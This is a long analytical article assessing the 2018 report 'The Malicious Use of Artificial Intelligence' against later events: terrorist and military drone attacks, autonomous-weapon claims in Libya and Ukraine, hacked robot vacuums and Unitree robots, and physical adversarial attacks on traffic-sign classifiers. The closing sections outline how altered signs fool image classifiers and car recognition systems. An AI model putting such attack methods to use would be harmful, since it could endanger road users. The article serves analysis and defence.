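# Physical security threats in the 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

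## What did the 2018 report forecast about physical attacks, and why?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a report of about 100 pages on how people could use AI to do deliberate harm. Miles Brundage of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and 24 co-authors published it in February 2018. The report covers attacks on computers, on people and physical infrastructure, and on political life. The physical part deals with what attackers might do with their own drones and other robots, and what might happen if they took over somebody else's.

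The report began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and participants then discussed possible attacks and possible defences in groups. Some of them met again the next day to vote on which defences seemed useful and tractable. The guests included machine-learning researchers, such as Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and people who wrote about drones and autonomous weapons, such as Paul Scharre, Heather Roff and Ulrike Franke. A year of research and drafting followed. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. The institutions included the Oxford and Cambridge centres; OpenAI, then a non-profit research company; the Electronic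 Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group; and the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorted threats into three domains. Digital security concerns computer systems and the data on them. Physical security means safety from physical attacks on people or infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to debate public matters truthfully and act on the result. The domains overlap. For example, hacking a car to crash it is a digital attack with a physical outcome. The report defined "malicious use" loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, so the term covers armies as well as terrorist cells. The report left out wider effects of AI such as lost jobs and corporate concentration.

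### From the properties of AI to changes in attacks

The report bases its forecasts about physical attacks on general properties of AI and the attacks those properties would make easier, rather than on a count of past incidents. Suppose a small group wants to kill one person in a crowd with a drone carrying explosives. If a human flies it by remote control, the group needs a pilot for every drone, a radio link that nobody jams, and someone willing to watch the victim on a screen until the explosion.

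AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so attackers may not have to invent much. A drone that finds its own way to deliver a parcel need not differ much from one that delivers a bomb. AI research also spreads quickly. In 2018, researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, and many papers came with source code. Attackers might struggle to pay for drones or powerful computers, but they could get software and scientific findings much more easily.

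The report called an AI system efficient if, once trained and deployed, it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a human could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies of the system would let it complete many more instances of the task. Software that replaces a drone's pilot would be both, because flying a second drone would require another copy of the software instead of another pilot. This definition of efficiency leaves out training, where the report held that humans still did much better than machines at most tasks. The omission matters little to the argument, since an attacker who copies a finished system doesn't have to train it.

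AI systems can also do some things better than any person, and according to the report, there is no reason in principle why harmful tasks should be an exception. They let attackers keep their distance from victims, so someone who launches an autonomous drone need not be at the scene or look at the person it kills. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. One is the adversarial example, an input altered to make an AI system misread it, such as a stop sign marked so that a car's software takes it for something else.

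From these properties the report derived three changes, which it expected if adequate defences did not appear. The first was that existing threats would expand. Cheap piloting software would let groups without a trained pilot carry out attacks, and let groups that already had one attack more often. Once an attack takes less money and effort, more targets start to look worthwhile. The report added that people may be readier to attack if they expect to stay anonymous and to feel less for the victim. As evidence, it noted that military drone operators, who must still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because it suggests that remote killing distresses the people who watch it, but not that this distress deters would-be attackers. The report said only that a large effect was plausible.

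"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also forecast new kinds of attack. Software could choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm, which no team of humans could realistically do. Autonomous machines could also keep working where no control signal reaches them, such as under water or near a jammer. Defenders who adopt AI would become vulnerable in new ways too. If one central server directs many robots, or many robots run identical software, a single successful attack could make them all fail together.

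Attackers have usually had to choose between striking often and striking precisely, because precision takes labour. Automation weakens that trade-off, so the authors also expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. In the drone example, the group could use face recognition to target particular people, where it might once have bombed the whole crowd.

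"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" attributed the growing threat of physical attacks to cheap computing and cheap robots as well as AI. According to the report, hobbyist drones controlled by people rather than by AI had let the jihadist group Islamic State attack from the air.

### Five scenarios and a cleaning robot

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrated the physical threats with five kinds of attack. Terrorists might repurpose commercial systems, such as by using drones or autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes. Automation, such as a long-range rifle that aims itself, might give low-skill individuals abilities that used to take long training. One person might launch many armed autonomous drones and do as much damage as used to take a larger force. Swarms of coordinating robots might monitor large areas and carry out rapid joint attacks.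 Autonomy might also let attackers be further from an attack in time and space, even when it happens where nobody could communicate with the machine.

These categories overlap a good deal. An attack with fifty commercial drones would count as both repurposing and increased scale, but the drones would be a swarm only if they coordinated with each other.

A short story in the form of an interim incident report accompanies the list. A cleaning robot of the same brand that a Berlin ministry uses enters the ministry's car park at night, follows the ministry's own robots indoors and cleans alongside them. On the day of the attack, it recognises the finance minister and drives towards her, and a bomb inside it kills her. Investigators trace the robot to a shop where somebody bought it with cash, but they find no further leads.

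In this scenario, the killer buys a robot that looks like the ministry's cleaning robots and does not hack the ministry's own machines. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), the company's statement on the report, summarised this, not quite accurately, as attackers hacking a cleaning robot. The two attacks call for different defences, since better computer security in the ministry's own robots would not have kept the lookalike out.

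The report separately forecast that attackers would hack AI-run machines that other people own and rely on. These are cyber-physical systems, meaning machines or installations whose physical behaviour is controlled by software, such as cars or power grids. An attacker might take over a service robot remotely and use it to hurt people indoors. Household and industrial devices on the internet were already notoriously insecure, and the authors thought that subverting an AI system in charge of something important could do more damage than would be possible with humans in control. They also cited some evidence that people trust mobile robots too much. They judged the danger most acute for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The EFF highlighted this mix of AI and computer insecurity when it co-released the report, arguing that insecure computers make a poor platform for high-stakes machine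 learning. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave larger-scale examples, in which attackers crash fleets of autonomous vehicles and hold critical infrastructure to ransom.

### Why attack would outrun defence

The report's central prediction about physical security was that a gap would open in the near term between what attackers could do and what defenders could stop, and that it would grow. One reason was that radar, lasers, nets and the staff to run them are expensive, so almost nobody buys them except the owners of airports and military bases. The report called such guarded places hard targets and contrasted them with soft targets, such as areas full of people, which are everywhere. Another reason was that the hardware and software for an attack were spreading to anyone who wanted them.

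"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argues that geography makes physical attacks harder to defend against. One company with a good spam filter can protect an enormous number of email users at once, but the report identifies no physical equivalent. Physical attacks can happen anywhere, and many people live in regions that cannot afford large-scale defences.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also points to the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop one attacking drone divided by what that drone cost the attacker. In a hypothetical case where a $100,000 interceptor stops a $1,000 drone, the ratio is 100. An attacker who sends a hundred of these drones spends $100,000, while the defender spends $10 million to stop them all. If each drone needs a pilot, the supply of pilots limits how often attackers can do this. If the drones are autonomous, the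 limit is the attacker's budget, which is why automation made the ratio a particular concern in the report.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted limits on what attackers could do. Armies and police forces would keep their advantage in resources, and AI would help intelligence services find plotters. Someone who wanted to drop a bomb would still have to obtain one, and the report considered controls on explosives in developed countries reasonably effective. It rated the most massive harms the least likely, because the organisations with most to lose would defend themselves first. The predicted gap in defences therefore mainly concerns ordinary places and small attackers. The report was vaguer about how long the gap would last. It placed the "medium term", when both malicious uses of AI and defences against them would be common, five or more years away, but it also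 described an extended risk period with no end date.

### The position in 2018

Robots were already common. Manufacturers supplied 254,000 industrial robots in 2015, up from 121,000 in 2010, and sold about 5.4 million service robots for personal and domestic use. Americans had registered more than 670,000 drones with the aviation authorities. Humans still directed most of these machines, although within a decade drones had gone from being hard to fly to stabilising themselves.

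Humans also piloted the drones in the attacks that the report could cite. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) puts the Islamic State's campaign at between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria at its peak in spring 2017. By September of that year, reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven a month. The campaign makes the forecasts harder to test, because a non-state group reached the peak rate with simple commercial drones and no autonomy. A later rise in drone attacks would therefore not by itself show that AI had contributed.

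The report's second example is Hamas, the Palestinian group that controlled Gaza. The report cites a 2017 newspaper story about Israel shooting down a Hamas drone. This is apparently the event in Reuters' *Israel shoots down Hamas drone from Gaza Strip* (2017), in which a fighter jet brought the drone down into the Mediterranean. The evidence is thinner here because the drone never reached a target.

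On the night of 5–6 January 2018, weeks before the report was published, 13 small drones carrying explosives headed for two Russian bases in Syria, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Russia announced that its forces had stopped all of them. Some Western media called this the first attack by a drone swarm. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* rejected the label because the drones in a swarm communicate with each other, and these flew in a loose formation at most.

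Autonomous drones already existed, mostly as demonstrations and expensive consumer gadgets. The New York Times' *The Pentagon's Terminator Conundrum* (2016) describes a US military test of a drone of a type sold on Amazon. With added AI software and nobody piloting it, the drone picked out men carrying replica rifles in a mock village. When the 2018 report came out, Metz's newspaper article about it, *Good News* (2018), used the example of a new drone from the start-up Skydio that could follow a person by itself. The drone cost $2,499 and used ordinary cameras, open-source software and low-cost chips, according to the version of the article in The Bend Bulletin, *AI is getting cheaper, making it easier to misuse* (2018).

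### What can fairly be tested

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" presents its scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and warns that some might prove technically impossible within five years or never happen at all. It gives no probabilities and acknowledges many disagreements among its authors. It would therefore be unfair to fault the report because one scenario, in which a cleaning robot kills a finance minister, has not happened. The report is firmer in its general expectations that threats will expand and change in character and that the gap between attack and defence will grow, and events can count against those.

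Sources differ on the period the forecasts cover. Cussins took the report to cover only technology that was already available or likely within five years, which sets the end date at February 2023. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* gave the period as five to ten years, and co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also referred to "the next five to ten years" in Cambridge's press release. The longer period ends in February 2028. An event in 2025 therefore supports the direction of a forecast but came too late to meet the five-year deadline.

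The score also depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. The US Defense Department adopted a similar definition in 2012. When it revised the policy in 2023, it removed the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The revised wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a supervisor can override, provided they can attack without further input. A drone that a person steers to a target does not qualify if the software only keeps it level.

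Four criteria apply to each forecast: whether anyone has demonstrated the capability, whether states have used it, whether non-state actors have used it, and whether AI made the difference. The first is easy to meet. The 2016 test in the mock village demonstrated the ability to find armed people before the authors met in Oxford.

Use by states is a stricter test, though armies have money and engineers that a terrorist cell lacks. Use by non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, insurgents, criminal organisations and individuals acting outside any government, needs a separate test because the authors thought that some of the most worrying attacks might come from small groups and lone individuals. The war in Ukraine shows why the two tests should be separate. Armed forces there have built AI-guided drones on civilian technology, according to New York Times reporting recounted by DroneXL (2026).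 *On the Horizon*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, treats the war as lowering barriers for violent groups elsewhere. Lower barriers are a reason to expect attacks by such groups, but they are not evidence that any have happened.

It is hardest to establish whether AI made the difference. An early sceptic, Ilia Kolochenko of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that criminals who used machine learning succeeded because of basic lapses in their victims' security, and that the technology was only an "auxiliary accelerator". He was talking about computer crime, where he expected no revolution for at least five years. The same doubt applies to drones. If a human pilot could have carried out an attack with the same result, it is mainly evidence about cheap aircraft, not AI.

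## Have drones, swarms and AI targeting been used as forecast?

Armed drones have spread since 2018 roughly as the report expected, but AI seems to have contributed little to this outside the war in Ukraine. Discussions of "drone attacks" often don't distinguish between weaponised drones, self-guiding drones and swarms. Weaponised drones are now common, a few armies have self-guiding ones, and there is little evidence of swarms in combat.

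### What AI adds to a drone

A piloted drone usually needs a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. Many drones also use satellite signals to find their position. Defenders can jam both, or send false satellite signals that send a drone off course. Ukraine reported that Russia launched 188 long-range drones in one night on 26 November 2024, and that Ukrainian forces brought down 76, sent 95 off course with false signals and let 17 through.

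AI software can keep a drone on its route without satellite navigation by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain. It can recognise the kinds of object it was trained on, such as tanks. It can also steer the drone into a target over the last stretch, even if the pilot has lost contact.

These functions differ greatly in how much they automate. A drone with preset coordinates flies to a place and attacks whatever is there, which requires an autopilot but no AI. With last-stretch homing, a person picks the target and the software follows it. A drone is an autonomous weapon only if the software also picks the target.

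The 2018 report predicted that autonomy would be useful near jammers, and jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards it. But drones can also avoid jamming without AI. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how Russia introduced drones that a human flies through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link.

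### Attacks by armed groups

The researcher Håvard Haugstvedt counted 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state actors between 2006 and 2023, more than 91% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. There were 252 in 2017, when Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa. The annual total fell to 35 in 2018, was 129, 105, 206 and 116 over the next four years, and reached a record 265 in 2023.

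The evidence is mixed for the forecast that attacks would expand. No full year between the report's publication and its five-year deadline had as many attacks as 2017. But attacks have trended upward since their low point in 2018, and they no longer depend on one group holding two cities.

Haugstvedt's figures on targets fit the report better. Well-protected "hard" targets accounted for 71.4% of the attacks in Haugstvedt's 2020 study and 57.8% in the version that runs to 2023. Since the longer version includes the older attacks, the share among recent ones is presumably below 57.8%.

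The dataset covers armed drones of every kind, so it can't show whether AI contributed. The individual cases suggest it mostly didn't. *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (Ware, 2019) reports that the 13 drones that headed for Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 used satellite navigation to fly towards a preset target. On 4 August 2018, attackers sent two drones carrying explosives towards Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at a parade in Caracas. He survived, and Paterson and Khalil link the attempt to defectors from the Venezuelan military. On 7 November 2021, attackers used drones carrying explosives against the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who also survived. No public evidence shows that AI guided the drones in either attempt.

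Later attacks were larger but didn't obviously rely more on AI. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Paterson and Khalil. Some hit surveillance equipment along the Gaza border, which slowed the Israeli response. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024, had its own drone unit and workshops. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen with Iranian backing, have struck from the greatest distance. One of their drones killed a person in Tel Aviv on 19 July 2024. Long-range drones of this type generally guide themselves to preset coordinates but don't look for targets. Mexican cartels and jihadist groups in Africa have also taken up drones, again without any known use of AI to select targets.

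### Plots by individuals and small cells

Paterson and Khalil list drone plots by individuals and small groups, as does Dass (2026) in the Jamestown Foundation article *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*. The table lists some of these plots.

| Date | Place | Case | Role of the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | United States | The FBI arrested a man who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol | Carrying explosives |
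| 2023 | United Kingdom | A court case exposed a PhD student who was building a drone for Islamic State | Attacks in conflict zones |
| 2024 | Arizona | Police arrested a teenager over a plan to attack a Pride parade | Carrying explosives |
| 2024 | Tennessee | The FBI arrested a man over a plan to attack a power station; he later pleaded guilty | Carrying explosives |
| May 2025 | Michigan | Prosecutors charged a National Guard member over a planned mass shooting at a military base | Scouting |
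| October 2025 | Belgium | Police uncovered a plot against the prime minister and other politicians | Delivering a "load" |
| November 2025 | Queensland | Police arrested seven people who had explosive material and homemade guns | Carrying a bomb |
| March 2026 | Kuwait | Authorities arrested an alleged cell of the Lebanese group Hezbollah | Unclear |

Neither Dass nor Paterson and Khalil describe AI guidance in any of these cases, and the authorities intervened before any of the planned attacks took place. Outside war zones, drones have been used in completed attacks mainly for reconnaissance. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had surveyed them with a drone, and somebody used one to scout before an attempt to kill Donald Trump in 2024.

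Paterson and Khalil write that violent plots involving drones have increased sharply over five years. That seems likely, but their evidence is a list of known cases rather than a dataset, and such a list would also grow if police looked harder for drones.

### What armies have done

Armies have moved closer to the 2018 forecasts. The first famous claim of an autonomous attack came from Libya. In March 2021, a panel of UN experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating opponents in 2020 with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, though many headlines reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve an attack. The panel's account is evidence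 that somebody had brought such a weapon to a war, but it doesn't establish that the software chose a victim.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, looks more like the attacks described in the 2018 report. Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks, brought them deep into Russia and launched them at military airbases, damaging or destroying aircraft. Ukraine said that human pilots flew the 117 drones, with AI as a backup if a drone lost its signal. Secrecy and proximity seem to have mattered more than autonomy. Paterson and Khalil call the raid a blueprint for attacks elsewhere, which is plausible because smuggling drones close to their targets does not depend on AI.

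AI also helps people find targets. Ukraine's experimental Avengers software scans video from drones and fixed cameras and has picked out about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. This is AI target selection in a broad sense, but people decide whether to attack.

Two reports from 2026 describe drones that attacked without a human making the final decision. In June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a claim about a Ukrainian test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. It is weak evidence without records or wreckage, because the Ukrainian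 government has not confirmed it and a developer has an obvious interest in making such a claim.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Physical evidence supports the second report. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed account of a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of this drone and of others of the same model that struck the city.

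Investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators also found minicomputers made by the US chip company Nvidia. Ukrainian officials said that the minicomputer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, which could have kept the drone on course, and code that showed what kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise.

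The investigators inferred from this that an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where software was supposed to choose the exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded close by.

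The missing antennas show only that nobody was steering the drones by radio. A drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The evidence that the drones chose their own targets is therefore mostly the code, and the people who described it work for or with one side in the war. Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two drones from the attacks, but Meduza notes that the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

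Still, the evidence is much better than for Libya or Chasiv Yar. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. If the investigators read the code correctly, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, even though a person had chosen the petrol station.

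The strike also supports the 2018 report's argument that attackers would use civilian technology. The minicomputer costs a few hundred dollars and is made for robotics and computer vision. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs and denied selling the computers in Russia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that buyers can get them on resale markets. The strike gives weaker support to the forecast that AI would make attacks more precise, since this drone missed. It also came more than three years after the five-year deadline, though within the ten-year one.

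Ukraine is working on similar weapons. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza adds that there were no reports of deaths from those attacks. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports that military officials maintain that people still decide whether to use lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. Both could be true if the tests are small. Until at least the summer of 2026, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that an operator had already picked.

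### Swarms and face recognition

No one has shown that the 188 drones Russia launched in one night acted as a swarm, though writers often use that word for any attack with many drones. The six drones at Zaporizhzhia probably made decisions on board. But if none of them was transmitting, they couldn't have coordinated by radio, so the evidence suggests that each flew autonomously alongside the others rather than as part of a swarm.

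The defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn found that people still coordinated nearly all the drones in Ukraine. Operators often fly them in what she calls a stack, in which a long-endurance drone watches from above, a second drone below it pinpoints the target, and another pilot flies in an attack drone. This achieves some of what a swarm would, but it requires several skilled people.

Israeli forces reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to find and attack militants. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has developed software that lets one operator control up to seven drones on bombing and reconnaissance missions, and Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones at Chasiv Yar a small swarm. States have therefore probably used small swarms in combat, though too few details are public to tell how much the drones coordinated. There is no comparable evidence that a terrorist group has used one, and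 nobody has documented an attack by the large autonomous swarms that the 2018 report and later commentators described.

There is also no documented case outside demonstrations of a drone using face recognition to find and kill a chosen person. The AI in current weapons searches for types of object. The Ukrainian Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and the software at Zaporizhzhia searched for tanks of gas. Drones do kill chosen individuals, but people direct them. During the 2024 offensive in Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's drone unit killed Uday Ghossah, the government's commander of military security, in Hama.

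Cases may have happened without being documented. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes its behaviour hard to reconstruct. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that the computer was unencrypted.

### Why terrorists have mostly kept to simpler weapons

Ware applied the 2018 forecasts to terrorism in the US defence website War on the Rocks. He thought terrorists would want autonomous weapons because they would be cheap and hard to trace and would keep the attacker out of danger. Groups might build them, buy them or get them through leaks. He called the threat imminent but conceded that an attack by "killer robots" was unlikely. Seven years later, he looks right about the price of the computing, but no terrorist group is known to have obtained a working autonomous weapon in any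 of these ways.

CSIS's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It argues that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and may expose the people involved. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. However, the brief lists attacks that combine AI and drones against chemical, biological or nuclear sites as an immediate risk.

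Paterson and Khalil put more weight on Ukraine. Violent groups have often copied methods from other conflicts, and the war has shown how much people can do with commercial drones, off-the-shelf parts and open-source software. Ukraine also reportedly gave Hayat Tahrir al-Sham about 150 drones and sent around 20 operators before the fall of Damascus. Dass also sees growing intent, and thinks a small drone attack could cause disproportionate panic, even though most commercial drones can carry only a few kilograms.

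These positions differ mainly on how soon somebody will package battlefield autonomy so that a buyer can use it without understanding it. Paterson and Khalil acknowledge that developing AI navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge, and they consider 3D printing a much easier step for extremists. CSIS accepts that terrorists readily take up technology once it's on sale and widely used.

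Lack of skill probably explains why lone attackers haven't built autonomous drones. It's a less convincing explanation for the Houthis, who have help from Iranian engineers, or for groups that already run their own drone workshops. These groups may not have built them because their existing methods work. Islamic State used human pilots at the peak of its drone bombings, and Hamas's drones in 2023 did what the attack required.

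Jamming may matter even more. Armies want autonomous drones partly because their opponents jam piloted ones. A parade or a power station usually has no jammer, so a terrorist attacking one gains much less from autonomy. Even groups that do face jamming have alternatives. Paterson and Khalil mention that the Chin National Army, a rebel force in Myanmar, fits anti-jamming technology to commercial drones.

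The suspects in the failed plots had to obtain explosives, get them to work and avoid attention from the police, and AI that replaced the pilot would not have made most of that easier. The jamming explanation, however, could stop applying fairly soon. If cities protect more public places with jammers, attackers will have the same reason to want autonomous drones that the Russian and Ukrainian armies have now.

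## Have cars, robots and infrastructure been turned against people?

An attacker who wants to hurt people with a machine could hack its software, deceive its AI through its cameras and other sensors, or use it as a weapon while it is working normally. Hackers have taken over robots in people's homes, but they seem to have caused fear rather than injuries. Researchers have deceived the AI in cars and drones many times, almost always in tests. No attacker is known to have used a driverless car as a weapon.

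### Hacked cars, robots and power grids

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet and cut its power from miles away while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a US highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. This was ordinary hacking: the Jeep had a human driver, and the researchers exploited flaws in its computers, not in any AI.

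Attacks on robot vacuum cleaners have been more clearly malicious. According to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), an intruder took over a Deebot X2, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in the home of Minnesota lawyer Daniel Swenson on 24 May 2024. Swenson reset his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began moving again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. On the same day, somebody steered another X2 around a home in Los Angeles, chasing the owner's dog. Five days later, someone shouted abuse through a third robot in El Paso until its owner unplugged it.

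The victims suffered abuse and a loss of privacy, but ABC News reported no injuries. Swenson thought it could have been worse, because a quieter intruder could have watched his family through the camera unnoticed. Nobody has established how many robots the intruders reached.

The cause is also disputed. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had also used on other sites, and said it had found no evidence that its own systems were breached. But a stolen password alone shouldn't have given access to the camera and remote control, because a PIN was supposed to protect them. Two researchers had warned Ecovacs about a way to bypass the PIN before presenting it at a conference in December 2023.

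The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes these takeovers, but nothing suggests that the intruders used AI or deceived the robots' own AI. The Ecovacs intruders apparently didn't need a method as elaborate as the one in a story from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which criminals use AI to work out which advert will tempt the administrator of a security robot, then infect her computer and steal her password.

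More capable robots have had similar flaws. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let attackers take complete control of two four-legged and two humanoid models from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and that the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum described no malicious use. But Makris pointed out that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models.

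The 2018 report's concern about service robots looks right in that the machines are insecure, but there is no evidence of actual violence. The lack of injuries so far may partly reflect which robots people own, since a hacked humanoid could do more damage than a hacked vacuum cleaner.

Attacks on infrastructure have had larger physical effects, but they began before modern AI could have contributed much. The 2018 report mentioned Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, and an attack on Ukraine's power grid, and it attributed both to states. There is no comparably well-documented case in which AI helped an attacker cut off power or water. Such a case would support the report's forecasts about AI-assisted hacking more than its warning that attackers would subvert AI systems in charge of important machinery, unless the plant that was attacked was run by AI.

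### How an altered sign deceives a classifier

Suppose a classifier, which is software that sorts images into categories, is a function *f* that takes an image *x* of a stop sign and returns the correct label *y*, so *f(x) = y*. The attacker looks for a change *d* that makes *f(x + d) ≠ y* but is small enough that a person still sees a stop sign. The altered image, *x + d*, is an adversarial example. The attacker may also want a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit sign.

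If the attacker can edit the image file, the alteration has to work on only one picture. A real sign is harder to attack because a car's camera takes many pictures as the car approaches. The sign gets larger, the viewing angle shifts and the light may change, so the same printed alteration has to cause an error in all or most of those pictures. A change of a few pixels, the 2018 report's example, might be too faint for the camera to pick up. The attacker also can't control the background, and printers don't reproduce every colour exactly.

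In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed that an attacker could overcome these problems. They trained two road-sign classifiers, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on standard test images, and altered a stop sign to try to make them classify it as a speed limit sign. In the stationary tests, they photographed the altered sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a smartphone from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

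| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary images misread as intended | Drive-by frames misread as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster | First | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | First | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | First | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | Second | 80% | 87.5% |

The first classifier identified an unaltered stop sign correctly every time, so the alterations caused the errors. But the test conditions favoured an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers, which they had built themselves, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the images more randomly, the abstract-art stickers produced the intended wrong answer less often, on average 70% of the time for one classifier and 60% for the other.

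A car also has to find the sign in a wider scene, using software called an object detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an early experiment by other researchers in which the same stickers failed against the best detectors of the time. Eykholt's group later adapted the method to attack a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system, under real driving conditions.

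### Tests on commercial cars

It was still unclear whether such attacks work on ordinary cars, because researchers had tested very few of these cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from brands that are among the 15 best-selling in the US. They recreated three published attacks designed to hide signs, prepared two versions of each and tried them on every combination of car and sign that the cars supported. This gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

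Twenty-eight combinations failed every time and two succeeded every time, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to models they weren't designed for. Both successes involved the same car and the stop sign. The cars only displayed signs to a driver, so a successful attack kept a symbol off the dashboard but did not make the car drive through a junction by itself.

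Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is "spatial memorization", in which the car's software stores a detected sign until the car has passed it. They showed signs to stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid the signs for up to a minute and then drove the cars past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

The software's memory makes hiding a sign much harder. If the software has ten independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack works 90% of the time on each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But memory makes it easier to trick the car into detecting a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments, the chance that the software accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real camera frames aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

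Memorisation can't explain all the results, though. The one car that didn't memorise stop signs resisted all the attacks, while the car that failed to detect altered stop signs did memorise them. Differences between the manufacturers' AI models probably matter too. An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses has to rely on an alteration designed for another model, which may not work.

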